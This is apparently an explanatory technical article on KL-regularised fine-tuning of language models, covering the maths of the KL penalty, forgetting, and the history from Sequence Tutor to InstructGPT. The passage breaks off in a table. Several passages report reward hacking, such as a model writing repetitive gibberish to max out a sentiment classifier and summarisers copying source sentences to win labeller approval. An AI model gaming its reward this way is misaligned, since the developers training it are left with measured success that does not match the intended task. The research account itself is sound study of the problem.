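# KL-regularised fine-tuning and the order of supervised and reinforcement learning in language models

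## The basic ideas of fine-tuning, KL divergence and forgetting

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Developers then train it further, on much less data, to answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems. This further training is called fine-tuning or post-training, and it has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate a fixed set of example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own responses, and a reward determines which of them become more likely. Either form can damage abilities the model already had. To limit this damage in RL, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from an earlier version of itself.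 Training with this penalty is called KL-regularised fine-tuning. Since 2017, developers have changed their minds more than once about how strong the penalty should be and whether SFT has to come before RL.

### The model as a policy

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of these:

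$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. In RL, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation, so a language model is a policy whose actions are responses.

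RL on language models fits the ordinary RL setup only loosely. As Lambert (2026) explains in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt usually comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action, and a single reward arrives at the end. The more important difference is the starting point. An agent that learns to balance a pole starts from random weights and has no abilities to lose, whereas a language model starts RL with many abilities, most of which the reward does not measure.

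### Learning from examples and learning from reward

SFT needs a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts paired with good responses. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the dataset's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token contributes 0.69 to this loss if the model assigns it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model assigns it 0.01. Tokens to which the model assigns a lower probability therefore contribute more. Pretraining uses the same loss on raw text.

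RL has no target response. It maximises the expected reward over responses that the model itself samples:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The reward $r$ may come from a second model trained on human preferences. It may also come from a mechanical check, such as whether the final answer to a sum is right, in which case it is a verifiable reward. The difficulty is that $\theta$ determines which responses appear in the average, and sampling is not something one can differentiate through. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ gets round this and gives the basic policy gradient:

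$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,]$$

In practice, we sample some responses, give each a reward, and change the weights to make each response more likely in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the gradient estimate much less noisy without changing its expected value. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a response did than expected. If three of eight sampled answers to a problem are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.375. With that as the baseline, the correct answers have an advantage of 0.625 and the wrong ones −0.375. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which is widely used for mathematics and code, calculates its baseline from a group of answers in this way, then also divides by the spread of the group's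 rewards. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm, trains an additional network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as its baseline.

The two gradients look alike, since both push up log-probabilities. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the relation exact by rewriting SFT as RL with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ when the sampled response matches the dataset's response and zero otherwise. A dataset response that the model would produce once in a thousand attempts thus carries a weight of 1,000, which exactly offsets its rarity, so SFT can pull a model towards text that it would almost never write. RL on the model's own samples cannot do this directly, because a response that is never sampled never receives a reward. Responses sampled from the current model are called on-policy data, while a dataset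 written by people or by another model is off-policy.

### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change its value, so it is not a true distance, although people often call it "KL distance".

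In fine-tuning, one of the two distributions is the model in training and the other is the reference policy, an earlier copy that developers usually keep frozen. Reverse KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{reference})$, an average over the trained policy's responses. Forward KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{trained})$, an average over the reference policy's responses. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, to which the reference gives 0.5 each, while the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

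$$\text{reverse KL} = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.368 \text{ nats}$$

$$\text{forward KL} = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.511 \text{ nats}$$

The gap widens as training drives the second answer towards extinction:

| Trained policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.637 | 1.614 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.685 | 2.761 |

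Suppose the reference gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training pushes one of them towards zero. Reverse KL levels off at $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, while forward KL grows without limit. Forward KL therefore heavily penalises a policy that drops something the reference used to produce. Reverse KL penalises this only lightly, because an answer that the trained policy no longer gives hardly enters its average. It is large when the trained policy often produces answers that were very unlikely under the reference. If the reference had given 0.99 and 0.01 and training evened them out to 0.5 and 0.5, reverse KL would be 1.614 and forward KL only 0.637. RL usually uses the reverse penalty, which in theory guards well against strange text but only weakly against narrowing to fewer answers.

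SFT also minimises a KL divergence, but a different one. Lambert shows that the cross-entropy loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{trained})$ plus the entropy of the data distribution, which does not depend on the weights and so drops out of the gradient. The loss is averaged over the dataset and does not include the reference policy. Plain SFT therefore has no penalty for moving away from the model it started from, and only the length of training limits how far the model moves.

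Nobody can sum over all possible responses, and the factorisation into tokens makes this unnecessary. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{t}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\,\big]$$

The divergence between whole responses is the sum, over positions, of the expected divergence between next-token distributions. The expectation is taken over prefixes sampled from the trained policy, so the penalty compares the models on text that the reference might never have generated. The total also grows with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 200 tokens has a divergence of 2 nats and one of 10,000 tokens has a divergence of 100, which makes per-response and per-token figures hard to compare. Training code estimates these quantities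 from sampled tokens, and defects in the estimators took years to resolve.

With $\beta$, the KL coefficient, as the weight of the penalty, the objective of KL-regularised RL is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. If the first of the two answers earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, moving from 0.5/0.5 to 0.9/0.1 raises the expected reward by 0.4 and the divergence by 0.368 nats. The penalty for this move is about 0.04 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 0.74 at $\beta = 2$, where it exceeds the gain. The gain and the penalty are equal at a $\beta$ of about 1.09. The objective has an exact solution, in which the reference policy's probabilities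 are reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. The penalty is meant partly to preserve old abilities and partly to limit reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

### The fixed reference and the recent copy

RL code for language models often keeps two older versions of the policy, which are easy to confuse. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually stays fixed for the whole run and is most often the model after SFT. The other, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, is the model that generated the current batch of responses, perhaps a few minutes ago. It matters because sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers like to take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the model being trained is no longer the one that generated the batch.

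The algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* deals with this through the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, here written for tokens. With $A_t$ for the advantage, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

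With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, because the expression is then constant. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by more than 20 per cent. A token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction keeps its full gradient. After the steps on this batch, the current weights replace the old copy and the next batch begins. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) says that clipping constrains how much the policy can change "in a single update".

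Clipping therefore does not limit how far the model can move over many iterations. A token whose probability rises by 20 per cent in each of twenty iterations goes from 0.01 to about 0.38, though each increase stays within the permitted range. Only a penalty tied to a fixed reference measures the accumulated change.

The 2017 paper adds to the confusion because it also tests a KL penalty with a coefficient called $\beta$. That penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, is measured from the recent copy and in the opposite direction to the usual penalty on language models. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version of the KL penalty averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39, worse than random. These results are good evidence that steps need a limit,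 but they are not evidence about whether a language model should stay near its starting point, because the simulated robots started from random weights that there was no reason to stay near.

The effect of clipping in language-model training depends on how many gradient steps a run takes per batch. Lambert points out that many runs take only one, so the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect; any restraint then has to come from the KL penalty. Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe, however, used four updates per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models and one for its 405-billion-parameter model. DAPO, a modification of GRPO, uses sixteen.

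### Drift and forgetting

Policy drift is the change in a model's output distribution during training, usually measured by KL divergence from the starting policy. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability because of training on something else. A model can drift without forgetting. For example, one that has learned to open every answer with a new stock phrase may have a KL divergence of several nats from its starting policy and have lost no ability. A model can also forget while its average KL per token stays low. If the probability of the digit that decides a sum falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the reverse KL at that token is 1.76 nats. Over a 500-token response, that averages less than 0.004 nats per token, but the model now usually gets the sum wrong.

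Forgetting was a known problem of neural networks long before language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that involve a one until it answered all of them correctly, and then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones. It got worse even at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which belong to both sets. Their second experiment copied a study of human memory in which people learned one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still remembered about half of the first, while the network got almost none of it right. Changing the network's size or learning rate did not prevent the forgetting, but training on both lists at once, instead of one after the other, did. As French (1999) recounts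 in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, researchers generally credit McCloskey and Cohen's paper and one by Roger Ratcliff with bringing the problem to the field's attention.

Preventing a model from learning also prevents it from forgetting. A lookup table can gain entries without losing old ones, but it never generalises. The tension between keeping old abilities and acquiring new ones is called the stability–plasticity trade-off, and every measure against forgetting, including the KL penalty, strikes some balance between the two.

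The best-known older measure protects the weights and not the outputs. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After the network has learned task A and reached weights $\theta^{A}$, training on task B minimises

$$\text{loss on task B} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta^{A}_i\big)^2$$

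EWC acts like a spring pulling each weight back towards its old value. The spring's stiffness $F_i$ is that weight's entry in the Fisher information, which estimates how strongly the network's outputs on task A depend on the weight, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old task. On handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task, ordinary training made the network forget task A as soon as task B began. Equally stiff springs on all weights preserved much of A but left too little capacity to learn B. With EWC, the network retained A and learned B. EWC did less well on ten Atari games in sequence. The agent learned several games, while an agent without EWC never retained more than one, but it still performed worse than ten separate networks. This is probably because changing weights that were irrelevant according to the Fisher information still hurt performance. Loke,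 Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They again found much less forgetting with EWC, but slightly slower learning on new tasks.

EWC and the KL penalty are closely related. For a small change of weights $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\,\delta$, where $F$ is the full Fisher matrix; EWC keeps only its diagonal. But EWC computes $F$ on data from the old task, whereas the KL penalty in RL compares the two policies on prompts from the new task. If a model is trained on mathematics problems, the penalty measures drift only on those problems. Whether it also protects the model's French or its politeness is an empirical question, because the penalty is not computed on prompts that test them.

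### How to measure forgetting

To measure forgetting, we need at least the gain on the new task and the change in score on tasks that the training did not include. The second number is misleading alone, because a model can keep its old scores simply by learning nothing. For example, method A might raise a mathematics score from 40 to 70 and lower other scores by 6 points, while method B raises it from 40 to 50 and lowers the others by 1 point. B may have forgotten less only because its training stopped earlier, and raising its mathematics score by another 20 points might lower the other scores by another 10. The fair procedure is to train with each method to several levels, plot old-task scores against new-task scores, and compare the curves at equal new-task performance. Lambert reproduces a comparison of SFT and RL in this form.

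A one-point drop on a single benchmark may be noise. Lambert reports that most post-training evaluations of reasoning models in the Olmo 3 project had standard deviations between 0.25 and 1.5 points with the set-up held constant. Large drops can also mislead, because many benchmarks accept answers only in a set format. A model that has learned to present its answers differently can lose most of its score even though it can still produce the right answers. Researchers can check whether the model has lost the ability or only changed its format by changing the prompt or looking for the answer anywhere in the output. These checks don't reveal the loss of abilities that the benchmarks don't test.

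## How the KL penalty and the supervised-first order became standard, 2017–2022

The KL penalty comes from control theory. In KL control, an agent maximises a reward while keeping its divergence from a given prior policy small. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016; presented at a conference in 2017) applied this to neural networks that generate sequences token by token. Other researchers were already training such networks on examples before starting RL, because RL from scratch often failed to converge. The supervised-first order is therefore older than the KL penalty for sequence models. But the examples only gave RL a starting point, and RL then overwrote much of what the network had learned from them.

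To prevent this, Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy $p$ of the pretrained network and trained a second copy $q$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}[\,r(\tau)\,]/c \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $\tau$ is a whole sequence. Multiplying by $c$ gives the usual objective of KL-regularised RL, with $c$ in the place of $\beta$.

Their main experiment was on melodies. A small network learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, with 38 possible actions at each step. Its melodies were dull, and 63 per cent of its notes were in excessively repetitive runs. The reward came from hand-written rules of music theory, including a penalty of 100 for repeating a note too often. The team compared three algorithms, two that used the full KL penalty and one that added only the frozen copy's log-probability to the reward. All three nearly eliminated the repetition, and listeners in an online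 study preferred the melodies of all three to those of the pretrained network.

The team also trained a network on the music rules alone. The frozen copy gave this network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, almost exactly the one in 38 expected from a model with no information about music. By that measure, the network had retained nothing from the songs it had learned from. The listening study did not include its melodies, so we do not know how they sounded to other people.

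A second experiment, on strings that encode drug-like molecules, showed a limit of the method. The team noticed that a model could score highly by repeating "N" or writing a long chain of carbon atoms, and added penalties for both. The final model still favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon. It produced more valid molecules than the pretrained network (35.8 against 30.3 per cent), but an index of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Jaques and colleagues attributed this partly to carbon already being very likely under the pretrained network. A KL penalty does little to discourage an exploit that the reference policy often produces. Later work on language models replaced these Q-learning algorithms with PPO but kept the penalty and the frozen copy.

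### The penalty inside the reward

OpenAI brought the method to large pretrained language models in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Paid labellers saw four responses to a prompt and picked the best. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO then trained the policy to score highly with the reward model. This procedure is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward that PPO maximised was

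$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The expected penalty is $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence. It splits into one penalty per token, so PPO needs no modification. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and three tokens are twice as likely, equally likely and half as likely under the trained policy as under the reference, their penalties are 0.069, 0 and −0.069. The last penalty is negative and slightly raises the reward, although the expected total penalty can't be negative. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF code still usually spreads the KL penalty over the tokens and adds the reward model's score at the end.

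Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It rewards varied output and keeps the policy within the range of text on which the reward model is valid. In two of their tasks, it was also part of the task definition. Labellers judged whether a continuation of a book excerpt was cheerful or vividly descriptive, and the penalty had to keep the continuation coherent and on topic. Their reasons did not include preventing forgetting, although keeping what the network had learned had been the main purpose of Sequence Tutor.

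When a model was trained with a sentiment classifier as the reward and no KL penalty, it answered every prompt with the same gibberish, including the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this output 99.97 per cent likely to be positive. An entropy bonus, which rewards variety without reference to any earlier model, produced more varied gibberish with the same score. Training therefore needed something to keep the output close to normal English.

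Choosing $\beta$ was harder, because runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference. For some experiments the team therefore fixed the distance and let $\beta$ vary:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

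If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 11, the relative error is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1 per cent. At 15 nats the error is clipped to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2 per cent. Doubling $\beta$ therefore takes at least 35 updates, which keeps the controller from reacting to noise. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text, or about 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token over 24-token continuations. With only 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred the tuned model to the original for 88 per cent of prompts in the cheerful task and 86 per cent in the descriptive task. OpenAI used a fixed $\beta$ again in its later papers on summarisation and InstructGPT.

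Other failures occurred with the penalty in place. In one, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model maximised negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. Because labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not prevent the explicit content. The developers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

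The summarisation models failed more subtly, by mostly copying. After training on 60,000 comparisons, they took 71 per cent of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts, and 98 per cent in their summaries of news articles, whole from the source. Labellers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of cases for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and hurried labellers can check a copied sentence quickly. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had been evaluating something other than the quality the team wanted.

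These experiments also included an early test of whether SFT should come before RL. The team ran RL both directly on the pretrained model and on one first trained on human-written summaries. ROUGE measures word overlap with a human-written summary, and the researchers judged accuracy themselves on 30 summaries from each dataset.

| Training | ROUGE, Reddit | ROUGE, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
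|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 11.9 | 31.1 | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| RL only | 11.2 | 28.7 | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| SFT, then RL | 12.5 | 31.6 | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

SFT followed by RL gave the best ROUGE scores and copied far less, taking 6 per cent of its sentences from the source on Reddit and 30 per cent on news. But it paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together, and labellers preferred the model without SFT in 80 and 74 per cent of cases. Given what the labellers seem to have rewarded, their preference is weak evidence against SFT, but it does not support SFT either. Putting SFT before RL became standard for other reasons.

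### The supervised model as the reference

A year later, much the same group returned to Reddit summaries with better-trained labellers and larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made SFT the fixed first step. The SFT model produced the initial summaries for labellers to compare and supplied the starting weights of both the policy and the reward model. A frozen copy of it served as the reference for the KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.05$.

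"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) gives two purposes for the KL penalty: to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. The second purpose explains why the SFT model serves as the reference. If most of the comparisons involve summaries from SFT models, the reward model is most reliable near those models, so the penalty should keep the policy close to them. The paper also used a separate network for PPO's value estimate, because when the policy and value estimate shared weights, updates to the value estimate could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

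The results were much better than in 2019. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for an SFT model ten times its size. The RL models tended to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the larger RL model's advantage over SFT. The RL models also benefited from comparisons that had taken thousands of hours to label, and the team was unable to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for SFT. The experiment therefore shows that adding RL helped, but not that it helped more than spending the same effort on demonstrations would have.

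The most important experiment in the history of the penalty was by Stiennon and colleagues, who deliberately varied $\beta$. They trained policies at a range of distances from the SFT model, using an earlier version of the reward model, and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the divergence grew, human ratings at first rose along with the reward model's predictions. The ratings then fell while the predictions kept rising, until the predictions were anti-correlated with human preferences. Some drift therefore improved the summaries, but too much made them worse, and $\beta$ determined how far a policy drifted. Later researchers fitted laws to this over-optimisation. The experiment measured only the quality of summaries, so it did not show what the models had forgotten.

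### InstructGPT's three stages

Most developers came to know the recipe used for InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything customers asked for. About 40 contractors supplied the human data.

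In the first stage, the contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them by SFT on about 13,000 prompts. The SFT model used as the baseline went through this data 16 times. Its loss on unseen answers rose after the first pass, a sign of overfitting, but further passes still improved its human ratings.

The second stage produced the reward model, with about 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every pair in a ranking became a training example. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

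$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The difference between two rewards is therefore the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first response, and an advantage of 1 corresponds to a preference of 73 per cent. OpenAI used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, because training one of 175 billion was unstable.

In the third stage, PPO trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts without human answers. The reward was the reward model's score minus a per-token KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.02$ and the SFT model as the reference. This penalty was mild on the reward model's scale, so a divergence of 50 nats from the SFT model reduced the reward by one unit. Human ratings were best at a $\beta$ of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor without a penalty or at $\beta = 2$.

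Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt 71 per cent of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and the RL stage took 60. Together they used less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days needed to pretrain GPT-3.

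### Why supervised training came first

A pretrained model continues text, so it often responds to an instruction with something other than an answer. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote several more requests for stories. A labeller ranking such outputs can say little about what makes a good story. RL also learns little from them, since it can only reinforce what the policy samples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a few thousand demonstrations was enough to make real answers common. The demonstrations also helped supply the prompts, most of which came from customers trying an early version of InstructGPT trained only with SFT.

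The demonstrations also gave the KL penalty a sensible reference. If plain GPT-3 were the reference, the penalty would apply to every step away from continuing web text and towards answering, which is the change developers want. The SFT model has already learned to answer, so using it as the reference limits the penalty to what RL changes afterwards.

The last reason for doing SFT first is that the policy then began by producing the kind of text the reward model had been trained to score, since most of the comparisons Ouyang and colleagues collected were between outputs of supervised models. The reward model's own starting weights mattered less. The team started the final reward model from a GPT-3 model trained on public language tasks, but got similar results starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model.

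These are good arguments for some SFT, but the paper's experiments hardly test them. The team tried several starting points for PPO, with one or two passes through the demonstrations and 0, 10 or 50 per cent pretraining data in the mix. They chose two passes and 10 per cent, and remarked that final performance did not seem sensitive to the choice. All the starting points had gone through SFT, so the experiment did not show what RL would do without it. Researchers did not seriously test other orders until 2025 and 2026.

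### The alignment tax and the pretraining mix

The InstructGPT paper also included an early large-scale measurement of forgetting in RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks that had little to do with customers' requests, and many scores fell. They called this loss an alignment tax, because training a model to behave as its users want had reduced some of its other abilities. The table gives scores for the largest models when the prompt contained worked examples. PPO-ptx is the version of PPO modified to reduce this loss, which OpenAI released under the name InstructGPT.

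| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On four of the five benchmarks, the model after PPO did much worse than the SFT model, even though PPO used a KL penalty. This was not true at every size. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the SQuADv2 score fell from 58.9 to 46.6 with SFT and to 48.1 with PPO. The difference between the SFT and PPO scores does not isolate the effect of RL, because PPO started from the gentler SFT version, with two passes and some pretraining data, and not from the SFT model in the table.

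Part of the alignment tax probably came from a change in answer format. Without worked examples, the largest SFT model scored only 15.8 on DROP, against 27.5 for GPT-3. With examples in the prompt it scored 35.9, slightly more than GPT-3 in the same setting, so it could still do the task and mainly lacked examples of the expected answer format. The PPO model scored only 27.8 with examples, so a real loss of ability is more likely in its case.

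To recover the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, the team raised $\beta$ in steps to 2.0, a hundred times the normal value. They tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. The scores still did not fully recover, and the reward fell considerably. Using the SFT model as the reference gave similar results.

What worked was to keep training on pretraining text during RL. PPO-ptx adds a term to the objective:

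$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}[\,\log\pi_\theta(x)\,]$$

The new term is the ordinary pretraining objective, with weight $\gamma = 27.8$. For every response the policy generated in RL, it was also trained on eight examples from GPT-3's pretraining data. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a weight of 20 or more reversed the losses on DROP and SQuADv2, and 27.8 worked well at all three sizes. Adding the term hardly changed human ratings. With no worked examples in the prompt, the largest PPO-ptx model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation.

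The two remedies differ in the text they cover. The KL penalty covers only the prompts used in RL, which here came from customers, whereas the pretraining data contains many kinds of text. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the pretraining data was critical. McCloskey and Cohen's networks had likewise stopped forgetting when trained on old and new material together. The test of $\beta$ shows that a stronger penalty can greatly reduce reward without restoring the old abilities. It covered one small model and two benchmarks, so it does not prove that a KL penalty never prevents forgetting.

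The pretraining mix doubled the training time and reduced some of the gains from RL. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest PPO model gave true and informative answers 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the largest PPO-ptx model. At 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 52 and 29 per cent. The protection also faded with longer training. When the team trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

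Pretraining gradients did not become a standard part of RL, and the objectives of Tülu 3 and DAPO do not include them. The KL penalty lasted longer, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the SFT model is still often the reference in RLHF. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models among those who have left the penalty out. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert refers to "different best practices" for RL with verifiable rewards.

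## What the KL penalty aims at and when it fails to stop reward hacking, 2022–2026

By 2022, OpenAI's experiments had shown that a little drift from the reference policy improves a model and that too much makes it worse. They had not settled which policy the penalised objective would produce if training worked perfectly. RL researchers knew an exact formula for that policy before anyone applied it to language models. The formula shows what a KL penalty can do and why the penalty is a weak defence against reward hacking.

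### The optimal policy

For a prompt $x$, multiply the reference probability of every response by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see that no policy does better than $\pi^*$, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

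$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this expression into the objective for any policy $\pi$. The reference policy cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence to $\pi^*$, a target that combines the old model with the reward. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, this differs from the divergence in the penalty, which measures distance from the old model alone.

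Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the reference policy is right 10 per cent of the time. The optimal policy is then right with probability $0.1\,e^{1/\beta} / (0.1\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.9)$.

| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Correct answers at the optimum | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 nats |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.41 nats |
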